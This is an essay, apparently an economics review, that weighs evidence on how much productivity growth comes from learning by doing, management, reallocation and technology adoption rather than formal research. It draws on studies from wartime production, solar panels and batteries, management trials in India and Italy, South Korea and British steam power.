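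Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The next 20% cut takes eight more aircraft, and the one after that takes sixteen. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found the same 20% cut per doubling for American ships, aircraft and military vehicles in the Second World War when they considered experience as the only cause.

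The usual explanation is learning by doing. Jovanovic (1995) reports workplace gains ranging from a few percent for some individual tasks to a tenfold improvement in assembling airframes. But much of what looks like learning, according to Jovanovic, comes from costly investment when production starts, as firms train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running. The OECD's rules exclude most of that spending from research, so the resulting gains still count as innovation outside research budgets, even though firms paid for them.

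### Shipyards and a car plant

The Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards built during the war, became the classic case. Hours of work per ship fell steeply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed this to what workers and yards had learned. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records of the yards' investment and the quality of the ships. Adding the investment data changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. Lafond and colleagues summarize the result as showing that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and that most of the gain in output per hour came from more capital. Part of the rest came from building worse ships.

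The economist Kazuhiro Mishina studied a Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers and found that, after controlling for capital, productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down production. The plant was still gaining experience at that point, so Mishina rejected experience as the source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their much larger set of products.

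In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed data from a modern car assembly plant to examine where its knowledge ended up. Workers were important in producing that knowledge but did not retain most of it, which fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity across hundreds of processes along the line. What one shift learned also reached workers on another.

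The finding supports Erdil and Barnett in one way, because it shows improvement coming from ordinary production. If other plants are similar, an employer could also replace workers with machines and keep much of the knowledge built up at the plant. But the plant would still need someone, or some AI system, to notice new faults and work out how to fix them. An organization that measures every process and records every fix is also doing something fairly close to research, even though statisticians would classify most of it as trouble-shooting.

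### Why experience, time and research are hard to separate

Suppose a product's output grows 20% a year. Its cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate, doubling every 3.8 years. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall about 5.7% a year. An economist who sees only these figures can't tell whether experience cut the costs or whether they would have fallen 5.7% a year anyway, perhaps because of research in another industry. Both explanations predict the same costs every year. If the company's research spending also grows steadily, it could explain the falling costs equally well.

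Lower costs can also cause higher output, because customers buy more when prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus worked out how this distorts the learning curve, and Lafond and colleagues set out the result, which in slightly simplified form is:

apparent value of b = (a + b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

Here a is the yearly fall in cost from causes other than experience, d is growth in demand unrelated to price, and ε is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Suppose experience has no effect, so the true b is zero, while a and d are both 5% and ε is 1. The apparent b is then 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, so every doubling of output will seem to cut costs by 29%.

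To separate these causes, economists need a period, such as wartime, when output changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not grow smoothly. US defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders rose and fell with the needs of the battlefield. Ford's output of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of work per car kept falling. This is what we would expect if cumulative output mattered more than the current rate of production.

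Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated the effects of experience and of a steady time trend together:

| | Hours of work per unit | Cost per unit | Contract prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the data cover | 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 523 military products | 7 branches of the War Department |
| Average fall per month | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
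| Value of b | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| Fall for each doubling of experience | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Share of the fall due to experience | 67% | 40% | 46% |
| Share due to the time trend | 33% | 60% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. The estimate for hours of work gives experience the largest role, but new machines also reduce hours, a weakness it shares with the early shipyard studies. The cost and price data avoid much of this problem and show much less learning. The effect of experience on contract prices is also fragile. It disappeared when they gave each branch its own time trend, though the margin of error was wide enough to include their main estimate.

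This is probably the best evidence that experience itself lowers costs, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in costs came from sources other than research. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product, so their measure of experience also captures the effects of anything else that grows with output, including research. They doubt that research explains their results, because military research often aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. The time trend is also hard to interpret because it could reflect research in other industries as well as improvements unrelated to research.

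Research can even produce a learning curve. Sinclair and colleagues (2000), whose work Lafond and colleagues review, studied individual products in the chemical industry. Costs followed production experience most closely for products whose makers had run specific research projects to improve the manufacturing process. A company that expects to make a lot of something has more reason to pay for research into making it cheaply, so part of the effect of experience in these cases may have been to make research worthwhile.

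### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are often cited as examples of learning by doing, because their costs fell as factories made more of them. Engineers have tried to explain these falls without relying on that correlation. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) expressed the cost of a solar panel as a function of factors that had changed over forty years, then calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost.

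Suppose a square meter of solar panel costs $200 to make and produces 100 watts, or $2 a watt. If better cells raise the output to 150 watts, the cost falls to $1.33 a watt even though the panel costs as much to make as before. If the factory also learns to make the panel for $150, the cost falls to $1 a watt. Kavlak and colleagues call such direct changes low-level mechanisms and link them to three high-level mechanisms: research, learning by doing and economies of scale. By this method, research accounts for a large part of the cost decline that people using a simple learning curve would attribute to experience.

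Deciding whether a factory improvement came from research takes judgment. MIT Climate Portal mentions better production processes that reduced the number of defective cells. Operators may have found those improvements as they worked, or a company may have set up a research project to find them, and the number of defects would be the same either way.

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, report that the price of lithium-ion batteries fell by about 97% in the three decades after companies began selling them. They estimate that public and private research accounted for most of the fall in costs, mainly through advances in chemistry and materials science, and that economies of scale accounted for less. Changes in costs other than materials made up only 14% of the decline. That share would include most savings on labor and on running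 the factories, but not the savings on materials from learning to waste less.

Much of the research took place after the batteries went on sale, according to MIT News. Scientists were therefore improving the chemistry while cumulative output was rising, so anyone fitting a learning curve would have attributed the gains from research to experience as well.

These studies are strong evidence that learning curves overstate learning by doing in some technologies, but weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. Batteries work with many combinations of electrode and electrolyte materials, so chemists have an unusually large number of options to explore. A trucking company or a hotel has nothing comparable. The method also classifies changes by their technical nature, so what it counts as research may not match what companies include in their research budgets.

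### How much growth learning could explain

Erdil and Barnett's figures leave 0.4 percentage points of yearly TFP growth for everything outside formal research. The wartime estimates allow a rough check on whether learning from experience could account for that much. Growth from experience equals b times the growth rate of cumulative output. If an economy's output grows steadily at 2.5% a year, its cumulative output eventually grows at that rate too.

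| Source of b | Value of b | Growth from experience, points a year | Compared with 0.4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wartime cost per unit | 0.055 | 0.14 | About a third |
| Wartime contract prices | 0.11 | 0.27 | About two-thirds |
| Wartime hours of work per unit | 0.22 | 0.54 | More than all of it |

The last row is the least reliable, since it probably includes the effect of new machines. The other two suggest that experience could explain a good part of the 0.4 points, even before counting better management or the copying of existing products, which Arora and colleagues found to be so common. But some of the effect of experience may itself come from research, as in the chemical industry. Peacetime factories may also learn at a different rate, and a steady supply of new products would make relevant experience grow faster than 2.5% a year.

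Innovation outside research budgets is common and probably large enough to matter for national growth, but nobody can yet reliably estimate what percentage of growth it accounts for. A reliable estimate would require records of research spending, output and cost for the same products, over a period when the three did not rise together.

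## Firm data on management and on reallocation between firms

Erdil and Barnett give better management as one explanation for the growth they don't attribute to formal research, and economists have tested it with experiments. Output per hour can also rise when workers and capital move between firms. Both have large effects on an economy's productivity, but it is harder to show that either could keep productivity growing for long without new technology.

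### A trial in Indian weaving plants

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial of management consulting that began near Mumbai in 2008. The trial covered 28 cotton-weaving plants owned by 17 family firms, which had about 270 employees each. Consultants spent a month in every plant and recommended changes. Randomly chosen firms then got four more months of help carrying them out.

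The consultants recommended 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines regularly and tracking yarn stocks. Before the trial, 93% of the plants that later got the extra help recorded defects in their cloth, but none had a standard way of analyzing the records and acting on them.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that output rose 9.4% in the plants with extra help, relative to the others. TFP rose more, by 16.6%, because these plants also kept less yarn in stock and needed fewer people to mend faulty cloth. Yearly profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. The help would have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year. Many owners had never heard of the practices, or believed their quality was already as good as anyone's.

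The consultants applied known methods and did no research. This is ordinary work in Erdil and Barnett's sense, and it raised TFP as well as output. A comparison of output elasticities misses such gains because it counts only what extra hours of labor produce.

The researchers went back in 2017 and counted how many of the 38 practices each plant still used:

| Share of practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
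| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants with extra help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Other plants in the trial | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Every plant that had received extra help used fewer practices in 2017 than in 2011, most often because a new plant manager had dropped some. But plants in the comparison group had dropped practices too, and the firms with extra help stayed ahead. By 2017 they ran 51% more looms per worker than the comparison firms, relative to where each had started. From this, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues infer a gain in labor productivity of about 35%. The estimate is indirect because they had no output data for 2017, and the sample is small, at 17 firms. Those firms had also volunteered, out of 66 the consultants approached, though they looked much like the firms that declined.

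### American training for Italian managers

*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) is a larger study that covers a longer period. In the 1950s the United States offered Italian firms training trips to American factories for their managers, and loans to buy American machines. In 1952, after firms had applied, the US government unexpectedly cut the budget, and only applicants in five provinces took part. Giorcelli compared these firms with applicants that lost their places.

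Firms that sent managers abroad became 15% more productive within a year and 49.3% more productive within 15 years, according to Giorcelli's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. After 15 years, 90% of them were still in business, against 68% of the comparison firms. Firms that only bought machines stopped gaining after about ten years. Firms that did both gained more than the two separate effects combined.

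Giorcelli measured productivity from sales, so part of the gain could reflect higher prices rather than more output. In a 2016 draft of the study, correcting for firms' markups made the effects smaller, but they followed the same pattern.

In both countries the new practices rarely spread to rivals. The Indian firms copied them to their other plants, and 88% of the Italian managers who went on the trips still worked for the same firm 15 years later. Better management therefore seems to have much smaller spillovers than research, so a firm's own profits give it more of the incentive it needs to improve its management.

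### How much management explains

In *Management as a Technology?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016) scored more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries on how they monitor production, set targets and reward staff. The United States had the highest average score. They calculate that management accounts for about 30% of the TFP gap between the US and other countries, ranging from 6% for Zambia to 52% for France.

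The estimate is based on the assumption that raising a firm's management score by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms' scores vary, raises its TFP by 10%. Greece scores 1.3 standard deviations below the US, so American management would raise Greek TFP by 13%, about a third of the 37.5% gap. The 10% figure comes from the Indian trial and from correlations in the survey. Management's share of the gap is proportional to this figure, so if the true effect were 5%, the average share would halve to 15%.

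These are gaps in the level of productivity, and most involve firms that have yet to adopt methods used elsewhere. Frontier growth is harder to explain this way. Erdil and Barnett attribute 0.4 percentage points of yearly TFP growth to sources other than formal research, which adds up to about 14% between 1988 and 2022. To produce that growth through management alone, American firms would have had to improve their management by about 1.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the current gap between Greece and the United States. Better management could plausibly account for part of that growth, but probably not all of it.

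### How productivity can rise when no firm improves

The US leads in management partly because its firms are better managed and partly because its well-managed firms are larger than its badly managed ones, so more people work in them. This size difference accounts for almost half of the US management score. A country can therefore become more productive when workers move to better-managed firms.

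Suppose two bakeries each employ 100 bakers, who make 10 loaves an hour each. One bakery develops a faster yeast, and its bakers now make 20 loaves an hour. Average output rises from 10 loaves to 15. Then 20 bakers leave the slow bakery for the fast one:

| | Bakers at the slow bakery | Bakers at the fast bakery | Loaves per baker, both bakeries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the yeast | 100 | 100 | 10 |
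| After the yeast | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| After 20 bakers move | 80 | 120 | 16 |

The move raises productivity by almost 7%, although neither bakery has improved since the yeast arrived. Economists call this reallocation.

Moving bakers to the fast bakery helps only up to a point. As it grows, its ovens get crowded and it has to cut prices to sell more bread, so each extra baker brings in less money. Once an extra baker would bring in the same amount at either bakery, moving people achieves nothing, even though the fast bakery still has better yeast.

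### Five estimates of reallocation

In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attribute 60% of US manufacturing productivity growth from 1977 to 1992 to changes inside plants, 18% to shifts between existing plants, and 22% to the replacement of closing plants by new ones. New plants contribute more when growth is measured over a longer period, because the weakest newcomers close and the survivors learn. Asturias, Hur and colleagues point out that estimates of the role of entry and exit vary widely between studies.

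In *The Reallocation Myth*, Hsieh and Klenow argue that such a split misreads the data. Foster and colleagues' method treats high sales per worker as a sign of a more productive firm, but a firm with a new product may have high sales per worker only because it hasn't yet hired enough people. Hsieh and Klenow prefer to check whether labor and capital bring in similar amounts of money across firms. Large differences suggest misallocation, which can result from taxes, subsidies or favored access to credit.

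By this measure, Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, calculated that allocating resources as well as the United States does would raise manufacturing TFP by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. China achieved some of this gain from 1998 to 2005, when better allocation contributed 2.0 of the 6.2 points of yearly TFP growth in its manufacturing, according to Klenow (2022), partly because the state-owned sector shrank. In India, allocation got worse from 1987 to 1994, which reduced yearly TFP growth by 1.8 points, to 0.3 points.

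Such estimates need very accurate data. If a factory reports its sales wrongly, it looks misallocated, a problem that Rotemberg and White (2017) examine. For the United States, the raw figures imply that worsening allocation cut manufacturing TFP in half between 1978 and 2007, which is hard to believe. Hsieh and Klenow report that the figures corrected for errors show hardly any change in allocation, so it contributed nothing to growth.

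Baqaee and Farhi, in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, reach a very different result for the United States. They attribute about half of TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 to customers moving toward firms with high markups, which charge far more than their costs. This shift can raise productivity because it moves resources to products that buyers value more. If two bakeries each spend $2 to make a loaf, and one sells it for $4 and the other for $2.20, moving $2 of flour and labor to the first bakery from the second creates $1.80 of extra value. They warn that their data are imperfect and that they had to fill many gaps.

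Hsieh and Klenow, with Daniel Garcia-Macia, also used employment records to estimate how much growth comes from creative destruction, in which one firm's better product takes over another firm's market. A firm that captures a rival's market should grow a lot while the rival shrinks or closes, whereas a firm that improves its own product should change size only a little. Most American firms change size modestly even over five years. The researchers concluded that creative destruction accounts for about a quarter of growth, and that existing firms improving their own products account for most of the rest. They had to infer these shares from a model because the records cover jobs, not inventions.

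| | Where and when | What moves | Share of productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foster and colleagues | US manufacturing, 1977–1992 | Business between plants, including new and closing ones | 40% |
| Klenow | Chinese manufacturing, 1998–2005 | Labor and capital, to where they bring in more | 32% |
| Hsieh and Klenow | US manufacturing, 1978–2007 | Labor and capital, to where they bring in more | About zero |
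| Baqaee and Farhi | US economy, 1997–2015 | Sales, to firms with high markups | About half |
| Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow | US businesses outside farming, recent decades | Markets, to firms with better products | About a quarter |

### Why these shares don't add to the share from research

The five estimates differ because they measure different movements. They cannot be added to the share of growth from formal research, because that share concerns what caused growth, while the estimates show which firms it came from.

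In the two bakeries, average output rose by 6 loaves. Under Foster and colleagues' approach, most of that would count as improvement inside a bakery and the rest as reallocation. But none of it would have happened without the yeast. If the fast bakery had instead made the same gain by reorganizing its night shift, the split would be the same and none of the increase would have come from research.

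Applying Baqaee and Farhi's half to Erdil and Barnett's 0.8 points of TFP growth gives 0.4 points, which is only by coincidence the amount that Erdil and Barnett leave outside formal research. Some firms with high markups presumably won their customers with products that came out of research, so adding the two figures could count the same gains twice.

### Do the gains run out?

Adopting better management practices and removing misallocation each raise the level of productivity once. The gains end when a plant uses all 38 practices or a country has no misallocation left. In China, improvement at 2 points a year would exhaust a potential gain of 30–50% in about 13 to 20 years.

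That can still be a long time. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that removing all the distortions from markups would raise US TFP by about 15%. At 0.4 points a year, that gain would last 35 years, about as long as the period Erdil and Barnett studied. After the first year's jump, the Italian firms' productivity grew about 1.9% a year faster than the comparison firms' for another 14 years. Anyone looking only at those years could easily have mistaken a one-time improvement for lasting growth.

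Management can also produce new ideas. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen count lean manufacturing, which Toyota developed in its factories, as an innovation in how to run a plant. In growth theory such a method counts as an idea, like a recipe, so a steady supply of new ones could sustain growth. But the Indian and Italian studies tested only the spread of existing methods.

For reallocation, the best reply is that new technology keeps leaving some firms too small or too large for their productivity. Hsieh and Klenow describe firms that must choose how many people to employ before they know how productive they will be. A firm that turns out to be more productive than it expected is too small, so it hires until it reaches the right size. By then, other firms have turned out to be more or less productive than they expected. Reallocation can therefore continue every year without improving the economy's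 overall allocation.

According to this reply, reallocation can continue indefinitely, but only if innovation does too. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, if firms' own productivity stopped changing, workers would soon stop moving and growth would end. So reallocation is unlikely to be a source of growth independent of research. It is often how an invention raises output, as when the fast bakery hires more people to use its yeast.

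An economy that reallocates slowly also gets less from each invention. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda found that US firms have become slower to hire when their productivity rises. Young high-tech manufacturers responded only about half as strongly after 2000 as at their peak in the 1990s, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lower responsiveness to change is part of America's productivity problem* (2018). Decker and colleagues regard this as a significant drag on national productivity. The weaker response could be one of the unidentified influences that held growth down in Fort and colleagues' data while patents per research dollar rose. In *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) also see evidence that weaker innovation and weaker reallocation both slowed growth.

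Lashkari and Pearce, in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, attribute more of the slowdown to research. Labor productivity in US manufacturing grew about 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. Large and small firms slowed alike, even as companies spent more on research relative to their size. The estimated effect of research on an industry's TFP was a third to a half smaller when they included the later years. That fits the view that ideas are getting harder to find.

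But the most productive firms, as opposed to the largest, mostly escaped the slowdown. Lashkari and Pearce give them little weight because they employ few people, which is arithmetically correct. But in an economy that reallocated quickly, these firms would have grown and employed more. Their apparent escape may be partly statistical, since firms that top a productivity ranking in one year are often just having a good year. If their advantage was real, the same research could have produced more growth if they had been able to expand faster.

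## Cross-country evidence on adopting existing technology

Countries can grow quickly by adopting technology invented elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth. Frontier growth happens in economies that already use the best known technology and have to find something better. Most countries are well behind the frontier, and their growth is the strongest evidence for Erdil and Barnett's claim that research contributes little to growth.

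Suppose a country has a quarter of US income per person, and its income grows 6% a year while US income grows 2%. It will catch up in 36 years, with income eight times its starting level, without having invented anything new to the world. Its growth then has to fall to about the American rate, because there is little left to copy. The country still depends on inventors elsewhere. If US technology had stopped improving at the start, the country's 6% growth would have ended after 24 years, with income only four times its starting level.

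South Korea's GDP per person rose from 11% of the US level in 1970 to nearly three-quarters by 2020, according to *Boosting Productivity to Sustain Economic Growth in South Korea* (Randall Jones, 2025). On average, it grew almost 4 percentage points a year faster than US GDP per person over those 50 years.

### How long technologies take to arrive

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years.

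Records seldom show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a country where use is growing faster than in another in the same year probably adopted the technology later. In their 2008 draft, they dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates for only about two-thirds of the cases with enough data.

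Comin and Hobijn then estimated how much these delays lower income. US TFP grew about 1.4% a year after the Second World War, or 2% including the growth in capital that better technology induces (1.4 ÷ 0.7). Each extra year of delay therefore lowers income by about 2%. A country that adopted everything 30 years after the US would have about 55% of US income if nothing else differed. If it actually had a tenth of US income, the delay would explain about a quarter of the gap, measured in logarithms. Their estimate for all countries is similar, at 25% or more. Other causes, including gaps in management, explain the rest.

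Adoption lags have also become shorter, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Part of this trend comes from the data ending in 2003, which makes it impossible to observe a 40-year lag for the internet. But the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, for which this problem is much smaller.

### Why early arrival did not mean equal use

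If one bakery in a city buys an electric oven, the technology has arrived, but nearly all the city's bread still comes from wood fires. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated both when a technology arrived and how intensively people went on to use it. Their data cover 25 technologies in 139 countries, including these:

| Technology and year of invention | Average lag, years | Average intensity of use, Western countries = 100% |
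| --- | --- | --- |
| Spinning spindles, 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships, 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephones, 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars, 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet, 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The percentages allow for differences in income, so they don't just reflect poor people buying fewer cars. The pattern is uneven, but over two centuries the gap in arrival times narrowed while the gap in intensity of use widened. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization update that adds newer digital and energy technologies, gives similar averages, with a lag of 41 years and developing economies using technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

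In 1820, average income in Western countries, counting Japan as Western, was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000, it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model and reproduced about three-quarters of that widening. In the model, the late arrival of technologies explains about half of the divergence during the 19th century, and low intensity of use explains the divergence in the 20th. If the gap in intensity had never widened, relative incomes in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

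"Intensity" covers many obstacles, such as taxes, scarce credit, missing roads and political resistance from established industries. Comin and Mestieri don't try to separate them, so they do more to identify the problem than to explain it.

The model also assumes that a new technology appears at every moment and that countries differ only in how soon and how much they use it. It can therefore explain why one country is richer than another, but not why there was something new to adopt.

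### Whose research a country's growth depends on

In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) tried to trace growth in the five leading research economies to the countries where the ideas came from. They inferred the flow of technology from data on research, productivity and international patents, which are informative because inventors pay to patent abroad only if they expect foreigners to use their ideas. They found that foreign research was about two-thirds as potent as domestic research, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five countries.

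*International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004) reports estimates that a country's own research accounted for about 60% of productivity growth in the United States, 35% in Japan, and between 11% and 16% in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Keller's own estimate for nine smaller rich countries was about 10%, and he concluded that most countries get 90% or more of their productivity growth from foreign technology.

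The 90% figure is uncertain because poor countries have hardly any comparable data on their own research, so Keller extrapolated from rich ones. Another method, which compares how strongly productivity responds to domestic and foreign research, puts the foreign share at only about 21% in the seven largest rich economies and 60% in smaller ones. Eaton and Kortum's figures come from a model in which research drives all productivity growth, so they are better evidence of how research's contribution divides between countries than of how large that contribution is.

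The American figure matters for Erdil and Barnett's calculation because they count only research done in the US. If their 0.4 points a year were 60% of what the world's research added to US growth, foreign research would have added another 0.27 points. Research would then account for about 35% of US labor productivity growth instead of 21%, before counting any investment it induced. Foreign research would also account for two-thirds of the TFP growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to other sources. The 60% split is too rough to rely on, but it comes from evidence about the US, where copying should matter least.

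### Why the result for each country fails for the world

Suppose ten equal countries each do a tenth of the world's research, every discovery spreads everywhere at once, and research causes all growth. Each country then gets 90% of its growth from research done abroad. If one of them closes its laboratories, its growth falls from 2% a year to 1.8%. Its government could reasonably conclude that research hardly matters and that it should concentrate on adoption, even though growth would stop if all ten countries closed their laboratories.

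So domestic research can contribute very little to growth in nearly every country while research as a whole contributes a great deal. In 1995, according to Keller, seven countries did about 84% of the world's research, and most of the others relied largely on the results. Erdil and Barnett's ranking is probably right for a finance minister in a small or poor country, but it can't be extended to the world by adding up the countries, because the world as a whole has no foreign research to copy.

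The evidence on adoption doesn't show that formal research causes most growth at the frontier. Some of the technology that countries adopt, such as lean manufacturing, came from workshops and production lines, and adoption studies don't separate it from technology that came from formal research.

### South Korea and the argument over capital

Much of Korea's growth appears to have come from investment rather than productivity. *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel, 1995) reports that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for people outside Asia. According to central bank figures reported in Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea's Warning*, the Korean economy grew 6.4% a year over 50 years. Capital contributed 3.4 percentage points of that growth, labor 1.4, and total factor productivity (TFP) 1.6, or about a quarter.

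Young (1995) had made this argument about Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in *The tyranny of numbers*. More people took jobs, workers became better educated and many moved into manufacturing. Investment as a share of GDP doubled, tripled or quadrupled in some of these economies. After subtracting the contribution of these changes, Young found that TFP grew no faster than in rich countries and Latin America over similar periods.

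Chang-Tai Hsieh disputed the result in 2002, using wages and the returns on capital instead of the quantities of each. Comin and Hobijn compare the two sets of estimates:

| TFP growth a year | Young | Hsieh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Singapore | −0.7% | 2.2% |
| South Korea | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Taiwan | 2.1% | 3.7% |

The dispute is mostly about Singapore and Taiwan. The two nearly agree on Korea, although other estimates vary widely. *Productivity performance in DCs South Korea*, a study for the UN's industrial development agency, finds that TFP accounted for only 5.5% of Korea's GDP growth from 1962 to 2000. In manufacturing, however, it finds that TFP grew 4.4% a year, more than half the sector's growth in labor productivity.

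All of these estimates may count foreign technology as capital when it arrived inside new machines. Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags avoid this problem. The four economies got telephones 25 years later than the average country and cars 18 years later, which was behind even Sub-Saharan Africa. They got personal computers at about the same time as the average country and mobile phones a year earlier.

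Because of diminishing returns, Korea probably could not have invested so much for so long in the technology it had in 1960. Korea's record supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that investment is important, but it doesn't show that investment could have replaced new technology.

Korea has now used up much of this opportunity. Randall Jones argues that diminishing returns to investment make TFP "the key to sustaining growth", and recommends, among other reforms, a better system for innovation.

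### Research that helps firms copy

Copying a technology also takes skill, because it may need adjusting to local conditions and engineers often can't write down everything they know. Keller cites a study of multinational companies that moved technology to foreign sites. The transfer cost averaged almost 20% of total project costs, even though in many cases both sides wanted the transfer to succeed.

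Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that this is part of why companies need their own research. A firm with a laboratory can judge which outside discoveries are worth having and work out how to use them, which economists call absorptive capacity. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen tested the idea on industries in twelve rich countries in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*. Among industries equally far behind the world leader, those that did more research later grew faster. Research helped industries catch up as well as innovate, so studies of the US alone, which has less catching up to do, may understate its return.

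Adoption and research therefore overlap. Credit for a copied technology may be shared by the foreign laboratory that invented it, the local laboratory that learned how it worked and the factory that put it into use.

But countries can sometimes benefit from foreign research without doing much of their own. De Souza and colleagues found that US public research raised productivity most in countries that did little research themselves, the opposite of what one would expect from absorptive capacity. They suggest that such countries benefit by importing better machinery, or by skipping a stage, as when people bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline. The findings may differ because some uses of technology require more expertise than others. Manufacturing phones takes engineers, for example, while a farmer can use one without knowing how it works.

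### When invention outruns adoption

Even if AI speeds up invention, the economy will still have to adopt the new technologies, which can take decades. Comin and Mestieri simulate a world in which the technological frontier begins to advance ten times faster in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. Growth stays at its old rate until about 1830 in Western countries and about 1870 elsewhere. An economist looking at the simulated output in 1820 would conclude that the new inventions had contributed almost nothing, although they go on to cause most later growth.

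A low contribution from invention can therefore mean that the inventions aren't worth much, or that few people are using them yet. If adoption is slow, a large supply of AI researchers could be very valuable and still add little to growth at first. Adoption lags are far shorter now than in 1765, but the gap in how intensively countries use technology suggests that early access to AI won't reliably predict how much work it does.

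Slow adoption doesn't particularly favor Erdil and Barnett's side, because employers have to adopt AI too. Broad automation requires millions of firms to reorganize their work, while automating research requires far fewer organizations to do so. But the resulting discoveries then have to spread through the economy, which is also slow. AI might also shorten the delay, because much of the cost of adopting a technology is paying skilled people to install it, adapt it and teach others to use it, and AI could eventually do some of that work.

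## Historical evidence from the Industrial Revolution and later inventions

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil and Barnett, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that calling AI's effect an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Britain did gain an enormous amount of horsepower, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered just as much. On this view, AI will be one part of a similarly broad change.

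Steam engines, unlike AI systems, could not help design their successors, which weakens the comparison between the two. The economic effect of steam is easier to check than that of AI, because economic historians have estimated how much steam power added to British growth.

### What steam added to British growth

British steam engines supplied about 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 160,000 in 1830 and 9.7 million in 1907. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate how this increase affected output per worker.

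For factory and mine engines between 1870 and 1910, the calculation has two parts. Steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year, and engines earned 2.2% of national income, so capital deepening contributed 3.9% × 0.022, or 0.09 percentage points a year. Steam power also got cheaper. After inflation, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00, which saved about £38 million on 9.7 million horsepower. That was 1.84% of GDP, or 0.05 points a year over 40 years. Crafts did the same for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam:

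| Contribution to labor productivity growth, points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its greatest effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Even then, it accounted for a little under a fifth of growth in output per hour. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, while economists complained that they could not find computers in the productivity statistics.

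Steam power spread slowly at first because early engines wasted fuel. An engine built before Watt's time burned about 15 times as much coal to produce the same power as one from the early 20th century. Waterwheels still supplied as much power as steam as late as 1830, and inventors first developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power.

Besiroglu is therefore right about horsepower, but new technology still mattered. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technological change, including improvements built into new machines, accounted for all of the acceleration in British labor productivity. Steam power was one of many inventions that contributed to it.

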